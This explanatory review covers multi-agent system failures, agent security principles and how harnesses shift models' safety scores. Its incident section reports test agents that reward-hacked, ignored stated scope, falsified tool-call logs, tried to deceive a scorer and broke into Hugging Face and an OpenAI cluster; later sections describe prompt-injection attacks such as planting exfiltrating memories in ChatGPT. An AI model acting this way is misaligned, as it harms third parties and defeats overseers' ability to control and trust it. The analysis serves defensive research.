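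A poor check can be worse than none if later steps rely on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which several stages had to produce a probability. The later stages did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the system still produced a confident figure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of investigation agents on three models. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

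Agents seem to need independent checks whichever model they run on, but the type of check depends on the job. Automatic tests can check a coding agent's work in seconds. Legal work needs a qualified person's judgement, and nobody can say for certain whether a long-term plan was the best one available. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives these as reasons why agents do unusually well at software and struggle in fields where verification is slow.

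### A task pursued by unauthorised means

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They had not been tricked by an outsider or received false instructions from a tool.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not let anyone in. The test's creators estimated that this was true of roughly 30–40% of the tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research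 carried out the investigation.

On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes. Other agents found the request and began using the service as a message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by July 13 about 1,200 of them had used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, shared ways to cheat, and gained access to the internet.

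The attack grew out of a misunderstanding about the scoring. Within hours the agents had a shortcut that produced the flag for any task, but they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and for information about how it worked, which they thought records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face might contain. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and from the next day about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

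OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained their flags, so none of this could have raised a score. METR interprets the records as showing that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, since many already had their flags. Early press coverage had said they were trying to steal the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. Agents had left notes for one another as early as May 12. An internal team saw some of this later that month, but the managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. By then, its agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

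OpenAI points to four patterns to explain why no attacker was necessary, two of which can arise in an agent working alone. One is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way that its developers did not intend. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to find hidden files or probe the test system became more frequent, and training reinforced them. The other is persistence. A payroll program that can't find a file stops with an error message, but these agents kept looking for another way and rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

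Many agents joined the attack even though each one's task stated clearly that it could use only the specified weakness. METR found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but went ahead anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. A few refused, and some of those tried to stop the others.

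The relevant safeguards are containment, monitoring, and training that rewards an agent for reporting a broken task. OpenAI acknowledges that it ran these tests without the protections its customers get. In a later experiment, it found that running a model with ChatGPT's harness and instructions can reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran its monitors on the records afterwards and found that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from OpenAI, which knew what it was looking for, and METR's inquiry did not cover safeguards.

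METR acknowledges several limits to its findings. Its team had six days on OpenAI's premises, worked within a scope that OpenAI defined, and could not run the main model. There was so much text to analyse that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that this model presented a misleading picture. Logs can also be unreliable, since at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The ones METR found were obvious, small-scale trials, but they are a good reason to keep records where an agent can't change them.

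Other companies besides OpenAI have had such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports make it unlikely that the cause was specific to one model, but they can't show how common the behaviour is without a count of the runs in which nothing happened.

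### Why safe agents can be unsafe together

The other two patterns that OpenAI identified, communicating without authorisation and adopting one another's goals, require more than one agent. In its reasoning, one agent ruled out causing unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The message worked like an indirect prompt injection, except that the sender ran much the same software and was working on the same problem.

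Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as any group of agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Sharing a file store is enough to qualify. By this definition, OpenAI was running a very large multi-agent system without having designed one.

Multi-agent systems can fail even when they are deliberately designed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), written for the Gradient Institute, argues that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It considers only agents controlled by one organisation, which should be the easier case, and still lists six ways they can fail. Errors can cascade from agent to agent, and messages can lose information. Agents built on similar models can share a weakness. Agents can also talk one another into a false consensus, misjudge what the others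 know, or pursue objectives that are each reasonable but conflict with one another.

Their report mentions agents for human resources, IT and finance that must cooperate when someone is hired. Suppose a company gives them these rules:

- The HR agent opens a record when a candidate accepts an offer by phone, and adds a note that the hire is provisional.
- The IT agent creates an account for anyone who has an HR record.
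- The finance agent starts paying someone only if that person has both an HR record and an IT account.

Every rule is sensible, and the last one looks cautious. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred changes their mind before starting. The finance agent checks both the record and the account, but the account exists because the record exists, so the second check adds no information and the error rate is still one in a hundred. If the two were independent and each was wrong one time in a hundred, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 hires. A company that hires 2,000 people a year would put about 20 people on the payroll each year who never started, where the system's designers expected one every five years.

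Each agent would pass its own tests, and none has more permissions than it needs. The fault appears only when someone traces the source of the finance agent's evidence. Repairing it also requires looking at the whole system. The finance agent could check the signed contract, which does not come from the HR record, or the provisional label could stay attached to the data and block payment until someone removes it.

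In one record that Cemri and colleagues analysed, an agent handling a phone service did not tell its supervising agent what format the service required for usernames. The supervising agent did not ask, and its logins kept failing until the task failed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

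The same paper suggests that a developer may be able to predict from a configuration's specification alone which of Cemri's failure modes it will tend to show. If so, generalising would be easier, because much of the testing of separate configurations would be unnecessary. But the claim rests on a few cases from one experiment, and one of the three cases the paper discusses does not fit the taxonomy cleanly.

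### What is new about bad combinations

Three ordinary scripts with the same rules would have paid the same 20 people. Conventional components also combine badly, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Human organisations have dealt with this problem for much longer. They keep audit trails, check their suppliers, and separate duties so that no one person can both request and approve a payment. Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend extending these practices to agents.

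They also list what they regard as new. Agents act too fast for people to step in. Many copies of one agent share the same flaw, so they fail together. An agent's identity may last only minutes, and nobody can deter it with dismissal or a lawsuit. Messages between agents can become unreadable to people. Most of this is new compared with human staff, but conventional software has always been fast and made up of identical copies.

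The more important change from conventional software is in how the parts connect. When two scripts exchange a record, a field marked "provisional" has a fixed meaning, and a reviewer can read what the receiving script does with it. But if one agent sends another a note in plain English, the receiving model may take account of the word "provisional" in one run and overlook it in the next. Agents can also form connections that nobody built. Two ordinary programs that share a storage service cooperate only if a programmer writes the code for it, so an engineer can list the connections that matter. Any place that two capable agents can both read and write is a possible channel between them.

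The urgency of this problem depends on how many such systems exist. Reid and colleagues spoke to a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents, apart from coding tools that split up a job. Customer-facing systems usually pass a request on once, with its full context, which leaves little to misunderstand. But agents within one company already interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and code.

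Microsoft recommends that agents prove their identity to one another cryptographically, and that no agent gain extra permissions merely by claiming a role. These measures would have exposed the "GO" message as coming from an agent with no authority to give it. They would not have helped the finance agent, whose information came from a genuine fellow agent that had done nothing wrong.

Fixed permission limits cover more kinds of failure than the other common safeguards because they apply whatever the cause. They do not prevent the hiring error, however, because each agent stays within its permissions. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

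| Cause of failure | Fixed permission limits | Checks on tools and memory | Independent check of results | Monitoring of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Partly: they limit the damage | No | No: data may leak while the result looks right | Partly |
| Compromised tool or memory | Partly: they limit the damage | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Misread instruction or growing error | Partly: some errors are within the limits | No | Mostly, where a reliable test exists | Partly |
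| Unauthorised means | Partly: only while the barrier holds | No | Partly: it may expose cheating | Mostly, by OpenAI's account |
| Interaction among agents | No, if each stays within its limits | No | Partly | No, if each looks normal by itself |

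## Why do established security principles need changing for agents?

Before fixed permission limits can protect anything, somebody has to decide what the limits are, and the system has to be able to enforce them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which appeared in May 2026 and has gone through revisions since, argues that both jobs are harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. The paper keeps the conventional principle that a system should distrust the program and check its actions from outside. It then describes four obstacles to applying that principle to a language model:

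- Instructions and data reach the model in one stream of tokens.
- The right permissions depend on a task that the user states in ordinary language, and they change as the task unfolds.
- A model that acts as the checker has no specification that anyone could verify it against.
- People write policies at one level of abstraction, and the system has to enforce them at another.

These are separate claims, and some of them apply to far fewer agents than others.

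### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional systems can mark memory as data so that the processor won't run it as a program, but nothing in a model's input enforces this separation. The harness labels each message as system, user or tool, but the labels are part of the same stream as the messages, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

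*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on hidden instructions in CVs, lists several attempts to make the labels stronger. Structured queries reserve delimiters for the system's designer and train the model to obey only the designer's part of the prompt. An instruction hierarchy extends this to several ranks, and segment embeddings build the rank into the numbers that represent each token. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* regards most such methods as best-effort heuristics, because attackers have defeated them with and without access to the model's internals.

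David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection. Prepared statements prevent SQL injection because a database already treats instructions and data differently. A language model doesn't make this distinction, so defenders have to add it on top of the model. They can try to detect injections, train the model to favour real instructions, or mark the data more clearly. These measures can lower the risk, but he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix as SQL injection does.

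He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. They should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. He considers filtering out known bad phrases a weak defence because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

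*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented if a model represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The paper points out that ordinary computers also keep programs and data in one memory and can't distinguish them without outside enforcement, which engineers added. So the proof, if it is right, rules out a complete fix by training alone, but not a new kind of model with the separation built in. Nobody yet knows whether such a model would be capable and affordable enough to use.

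Complete separation would also make agents less useful. An agent learns to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation, which is outside text that contains instructions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an entry in a project's issue tracker. The entry depends on a second one, so the agent sensibly summarises both. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

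Web browsers face a similar problem, since nearly every page loads scripts from elsewhere. But a browser can identify the address each script came from, the site's owner chose to include it, and sandboxes limit what the script can reach. An agent often has no reliable record of who wrote a piece of text, and its user may never have heard of the source.

Separation would not stop every attack either. Suppose an attacker changes the bank account number on a supplier's invoice before it reaches an agent. The invoice contains no instructions, and an agent that pays it is doing what its user asked.

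### Permissions for an open request

Android has a fixed list of permissions, and an app's developer picks the ones the app needs. The developer of a torch app can request the camera's flash and nothing else. The user can look at the request when installing the app, and an analyst can examine the code to see whether the app needs those permissions. This works because the app's code and purpose are fixed.

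An agent's security policy has to be based on the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a programmer who tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a project tracker, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the programmer made the request.

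Then the programmer asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs to read the page but not write on it. The system could erase the agent's context and work out a new policy from the new request alone, which is safe but loses everything the agent has learned. If the system keeps the context, it has to work out the new policy while the context contains text written by strangers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes software that translates requests into formal policies, which ordinary code can then enforce. A correct translation would permit the same actions as the original request in every situation. Nobody can check this fully, because ordinary language is ambiguous. "Do not share sensitive data" is clear enough to an employee, but a formal policy needs a definition of "sensitive" that covers every file the agent might encounter. The paper therefore divides the problem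 into defining the terms, making the comparison between policy and request reliable enough to be useful, and limiting how far the policy can differ from the request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) ranks turning a user's request into a policy among the hardest problems in the field. The policy has to be precise enough for a machine to enforce and plain enough for a user to confirm. The system could show the user a readable version to approve or narrow, but this takes effort each time. It could also use ready-made policies for common tasks, which are easier to verify but less flexible. A third option is for researchers to develop a formal theory of what requests mean. None of these approaches offers a guarantee yet.

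Agents arguably make least privilege easier to apply. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), which grew out of a course project, notes that companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can process, so the company can compute new permissions each time it assigns work. If the agent never receives a credential, it can't misuse it, however capable it is.

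That argument shows that per-task permissions are practical, but the agent's safety still depends on computing the right permissions. One measure of this comes from *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which trained a model to use no more authority than each task needs. The best of three training runs safely finished 97.63% of 206 routine tasks, but the other two, which differed only in their random starting point, reached about 86%. The paper also says that its tasks may have lacked variety.

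Existing systems derive their policies from different sources. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), Conseca uses only context that someone has designated as trusted, while DRIFT sets limits on the agent's tool calls and can revise them during the task. An attacker can't influence a policy derived only from trusted text, so any errors in it are accidental. But such a policy can't account for what the agent discovers during the task, and revising it at that point may give an attacker a chance to influence it.

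This obstacle is serious for a general assistant but fairly minor for an agent with one job. A company that deploys an agent to handle refunds knows what the agent will do, so it can write the permissions once, much as an Android developer does.

### A model as the checker

If writing a policy is so hard, it is tempting to skip the translation and have a second model judge each action. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what would happen if this checker correctly refused unauthorised actions 99% of the time. In ordinary engineering that might be a fine result, but an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

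1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A competent attacker would do better by using each refusal as a hint about what to change. The checker is also a language model reading text the attacker wrote, so it may share the weakness it is supposed to guard against.

Security engineers accept some probabilistic guarantees. An attacker could guess a 128-bit encryption key, but the chance is one in 2¹²⁸ per guess, and the scheme's security rests on mathematical problems that people have studied for decades. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts guarantees of this kind. When a model checks an agent's actions, a 99% success rate is different because it was measured on a set of test cases and may not hold for the cases an attacker picks. It is also impossible to prove that the model will always check correctly, because no formal specification exists of which actions it should allow after which events.

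Models can apply a written policy quite well when nobody is trying to fool them. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models received a standing policy and an ordinary task involving files, calendars, messages or settings, and had to decide whether to act or ask first. They were right 99.7% of the time when the policy required asking and 73.5% of the time when it allowed them to act, but the paper attributes most of that gap to faults in four of its twelve task templates.

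Developers can avoid this obstacle by building the checker without a model. A model can still draft the policy, as long as a person can read the draft and ordinary code enforces it. If the draft is wrong, the code will allow the same wrong action every time, but someone can find the mistake by reading the policy.

### Rules at one level, actions at another

An operating system can stop a browser from writing to certain folders, but it can't decide which cookies the browser should send to which website, because it doesn't distinguish cookies from other data. The browser makes that decision. Conventional computers have several such layers, and engineers can place each rule in the layer that has the information to apply it. An agent turns a broad request into low-level actions with few layers in between.

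In the earlier example, a browser agent comments on issue 745 by clicking and typing. For each click, a monitor at that level receives only a position on the screen, which doesn't show whether the click posts the comment or closes the issue. A network monitor detects only an encrypted connection to GitLab. A policy can refer to the action only through the web requests that the browser sends, which specify the issue and the text to post. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, therefore enforces its rules on those requests.

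Coding agents are harder to secure because they can run almost any command. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which covers a 2026 report from OWASP, describes a flaw in the coding agent Cursor. Cursor had a list of commands it could run without asking, including `git branch`, which programmers use to manage versions of a project. An attacker who tampered with the environment around the command could make it run the attacker's own program. The list made this easier because it approved the command automatically based on its name, even though the harm depended on what the command did in that environment.

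Long before agents appeared, security researchers used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a rule is about and the operations a system can check. For an agent, the size of this gap depends on its tools. If an agent can pay refunds only through a tool that takes a customer number and an amount, a rule about refunds above $50 can be checked directly against the amount. If the same agent has a general command line, nobody can list all the ways it might move money.

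### Label explosion

Information-flow control, which follows data after the agent has received it, runs into trouble of its own. Suppose an assistant reads three documents in one session:

- a restaurant's web page, which anyone may see but nobody has vetted;
- a payroll file, which only the HR department may see;
- a draft contract, which only the legal department may see.

The user then asks for an email telling a friend when the restaurant opens. The email needs only the web page, but the model received all three documents and the system can't determine which of them it used, so the cautious rule is to give the email all three labels. Only someone cleared for both payroll and contracts may now receive it, which excludes the friend. The email also goes back into the message list, so everything the assistant writes afterwards inherits the same labels, and they no longer distinguish one output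 from another. Even a later payroll summary counts as untrusted because of the restaurant's page.

This is less of a problem in an ordinary program, because an analyst can trace each value through the code and confirm that the opening hours did not come from the payroll file. The early time-sharing system ADEPT already used the cautious rule to label its files.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 families of code repositories. 12–14% of the inputs did not affect the output, so the cautious rule of assuming that every input does is right about seven times in eight for a single call. The share of irrelevant inputs is probably higher for agents, because a programmer includes each input in a prompt template for a reason, while an agent's message list also holds everything left over from earlier steps.

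*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring each input's influence, for example by removing it and observing what changes. Xu and colleagues found that removing an input works badly when the same content appears twice, because the model can still use the other copy. Their tool, Sightline, measures how strongly the model's attention (the mechanism that carries information between positions in the text) draws on each input. It learns from labelled examples which of these measurements matter. In a test on an agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked consequential actions labelled untrusted still stopped all 34 attack calls.

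Sightline provides a statistical limit on the average rate of missed flows. This guarantee holds only if new calls resemble those used to set its threshold, and attackers have an incentive to produce calls that don't. The tool is useful, but it adds a probabilistic control to a mechanism that people value for being deterministic.

A company can also divide the work among agents, so that the one that reads payroll never writes the restaurant emails. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without running a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their main experiments, they generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among 5 to 20 agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many ended up with a sensitive label.

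Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents lowered the count. Using more agents and connecting them directly also lowered it, because fewer messages then passed through intermediate agents, which would pick up the label. But every connection needs monitoring, and going from 5 fully connected agents to 20 raises the number of connections from 10 to 190. No arrangement eliminated the problem, partly because the simulation never lets an agent lose a label it has picked up.

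Conventional systems solve this with controlled exceptions. Declassification releases specified sensitive data, and endorsement lets the system treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. In the restaurant example, the user could read the email and approve it. Deciding who can safely grant exceptions was already difficult before agents, and people who receive frequent requests may approve them out of habit.

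### Eleven real attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its argument with eleven attacks on real products and lists the security principles each attack violated, in most cases more than one.

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | A file with hidden text made DeepSeek's chat service send out a user's login token |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin could use a testing tool to put its entire file system on the internet |
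| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed control codes from a model to the terminal without checking them |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own security settings |
| People as the weak link | 2 | A web page got an agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal, a trick that criminals use on people |

The counts are less informative than they look, partly because ten of the eleven cases come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, one of the paper's authors, who specialises in prompt injection. This kind of attack lets text from an untrusted source influence an agent's decisions, so it almost always breaks secure information flow, and a count of eleven out of eleven is unsurprising. The classification also depends on judgement. The paper's discussion of an attack on Cursor names two principles that its summary does not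 count for that attack. Including them would raise complete mediation to four cases and tamper resistance to three.

One of the attacks used ChatGPT's long-term memory to steal a user's conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* is Rehberger's own account of demonstrating it on the ChatGPT app for Mac. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page, and instructions on the page get the model to save a new memory. The memory is an instruction to include an image from the attacker's server in replies, with the conversation written into the image's address. When the app loads the image, which can be invisible, it sends the conversation to the attacker. ChatGPT uses its memories in every new chat, so the leak continues after the user has left the page.

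Rehberger reported the image trick in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on outgoing addresses to the web version only, and later released the Mac and Android apps without it. In May 2024, he reported that a web page could plant false memories, but OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He sent a demonstration of the whole attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix blocked the leak through images, but web pages could still plant memories.

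The fix was conventional, since it applied an existing check to a version of the app that had lacked it. Some of the other attacks also had conventional fixes. Amp needed a settings file it could not edit. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but its developers had overlooked `ping`, which can leak a secret in the server name it looks up. The pasted command is harder to prevent. A ban on copying from the browser to the terminal would stop it, but would also stop the agent from following a legitimate installation guide.

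### Research problems in an old discipline

The paper treats agent security as an instance of computer security, and the four obstacles it describes as unsolved problems rather than proof that conventional security fails. The field still has to find ways to separate instructions from data, generate policies that people can verify, and track information through a model. According to the paper, solving these problems should eliminate a large fraction of attacks.

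There is a good case that agents need new mechanisms for applying established security principles, not new principles. Security researchers had encountered the semantic gap, label creep and untrusted code before agents, and browsers became usable without anyone completely solving the problem of untrusted code. Researchers can also still use the principles to identify what went wrong in all eleven attacks.

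It is unclear how soon the mechanisms will arrive. In an earlier paper, the team called provable defences on top of a probabilistic model "perhaps impossible", and in the newer one they propose separating instructions from data "if attainable". David C advises people who have to decide before the research is finished that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it can't tolerate the remaining risk.

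## Does a model's measured safety hold once it runs as an agent?

The safeguards in the last section sit outside the model, so developers have to rebuild them for each harness. Training models to refuse harmful requests, resist prejudice and tell the truth instead changes their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and those changes are the same whether the model runs in a chat window or a coding agent. The best argument for relying on training is that it is the one safeguard already present in a configuration nobody has tested. It may also prevent harms that nobody wrote a rule for. Since most commercial agents share a few model families, a handful of training runs could improve almost all of them.

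A model that behaves safely in testing may not do so when it runs as an agent. Developers usually measure a model's safety by sending it a question and assessing the reply. In an agent, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) can change what the model receives, which may change its answer. An agent can also take actions, and a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request in words may not have learned to avoid carrying it out through a tool call.

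### The same questions through three harnesses

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, examined how harnesses affect a model's answers. The study used six models in their February 2026 versions and four safety benchmarks:

- **BBQ** has 800 questions about short passages that invite social prejudice. In many of them, the correct answer is that the passage does not say.
- **TruthfulQA** has 817 factual questions with popular misconceptions among the possible answers.
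- **The sycophancy benchmark** has 500 questions in which the user makes an opinion known. The safe answer is the one that does not simply agree.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench** together supply 500 requests. The model should refuse 125 harmful ones and answer 375 that are harmless, though some look suspicious.

The first three are multiple-choice. Each model answered every question directly and through three harnesses. In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. In the critic harness, a second copy of the model reviews a draft answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model (the "workers") answer them, and a final call combines the results.

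This produced 2,617 × 6 × 4 = 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after Gringras removed empty replies and faulty records. Gringras had pre-registered the study by publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when used directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 percentage points as too small to matter. ReAct and the critic were within that margin of direct use, but map-reduce was 7.3 points below it, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

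A drop of 7.3 points means that map-reduce causes about one extra failure in every 14 questions. This figure depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. It is one in 5 for TruthfulQA and one in 12 for BBQ, while the models scored higher with map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench. If the four benchmarks were weighted equally instead of by their number of questions, the drop would be about 5 points, or one extra failure in 20.

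### Where the answer options went

Suppose a passage describes a young man and an old man outside a robbed shop, and the question is who did it. The options are the young man, the old man and "cannot be determined", which is correct. The map-reduce harness might send a worker only the sub-question "Which of the two is more likely to have robbed the shop?", and the worker names one of them. The final call has the original question with all its options, but also the worker's confident answer.

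Gringras traced 150 questions through this harness. Lettered options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers.

To test whether this caused the drop, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers directly and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 186, which recovers

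(186 − 157) / (189 − 157) = 29 / 32 ≈ 91%

of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options therefore seem to explain much of the drop for most models. Some of the recovery may have a different cause, because the new prompt also told the workers to consider the options.

In another of Gringras's experiments, five models answered matched questions with and without multiple-choice options. They scored higher without the options, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, though some of the gap may come from the scoring, because code scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open ones. These results suggest that the problem with map-reduce may come from the switch between formats, when the final call has to fit the workers' open answers to a fixed list, rather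 than from the lack of options itself.

This is a fault in one harness, and developers can fix it. The developer framework LangChain has a version of map-reduce that gives each worker the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's. Users of the faulty harness still get worse answers, though. A harness that drops answer options could also drop a safety instruction, so Gringras recommends that auditors trace which instructions reach each call.

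### What the averages hide

The changes for individual models are often much larger than the averages.

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
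| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy results) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Among the five models with complete results, Opus comes first in every harness. Llama 4 comes last in direct use but second with map-reduce, because the scores of the models above it fell. A buyer choosing between GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 by their direct-use scores would have picked the slightly worse model for a map-reduce system.

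On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points. But Opus's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 38 points in direct use to 2.4 points.

Gringras looked for an explanation afterwards and found that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did this on about half of the questions and Llama 4's on about a quarter. Models gave the sycophantic answer 75% of the time when the sub-questions repeated these details and 60% when they did not. This is a correlation, and Gringras doesn't claim to have found the cause.

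The critic's small average effect also combines a 4.1-point rise in TruthfulQA scores with a 7.6-point fall in BBQ scores. On BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because a reviewer looking for bias pushes the model towards "cannot be determined". In a follow-up experiment that supports this explanation, models gave that reply to answerable questions 9.4% of the time in direct use, and 31.6% of the time in a chain of review calls with aggressive instructions to look for bias. The extra calls alone don't explain the increase, because a chain of the same length with minimal instructions changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. A developer can therefore change a measured safety score by rewording the instructions inside the harness.

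A harness that makes a model more compliant can raise its score on XSTest and OR-Bench while weakening its refusals of harmful requests, because three quarters of the requests in this benchmark are harmless. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of harmful ones, down from 94.4%.

### Can a single score rank the models?

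Gringras also estimated how far a model's overall score would hold up with different benchmarks and harnesses. The generalisability coefficient, which comes from the theory of behavioural measurement, is

G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_error).

Here σ²_model is the variance in the models' true overall safety, and σ²_error is the variance in their average scores that comes from the particular benchmarks and harnesses in the study. A G of 1 means that any similar set of benchmarks and harnesses would rank the models the same way, while a G of 0 means that the ranking depends entirely on which ones the study used.

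The estimated G is 0.251. The estimated σ²_model is about 0.00069, so the models' true scores have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Together, these estimates imply a σ²_error of about 0.0021, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. On these figures, a model that leads another by 3 points could easily fall behind it on a different set of benchmarks.

But the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation includes only five models, since Gemini has no valid sycophancy results. The combined safety score could therefore contain no information about the models, or it could rank them very well. Reasonable changes to the analysis also move the estimate of G a lot. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and 0 on the data before exclusions.

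So the study does not prove that safety scores fail to generalise. But, as Gringras concludes, it also gives developers no grounds for approving a deployment based on one combined score.

### Limits of the experiment

The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. That small share is compatible with a drop of 7.3 points under one harness, because single answers vary far more than averages do. The variance between the four average scores (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) is about 0.0009. An individual answer is either safe or unsafe, and with an average of about 74% safe, its variance is 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19. The first variance is about 0.5% of the second. The small share is still evidence against the broader claim that putting a model in a harness generally makes it less safe, because two of the three harnesses had almost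 no average effect.

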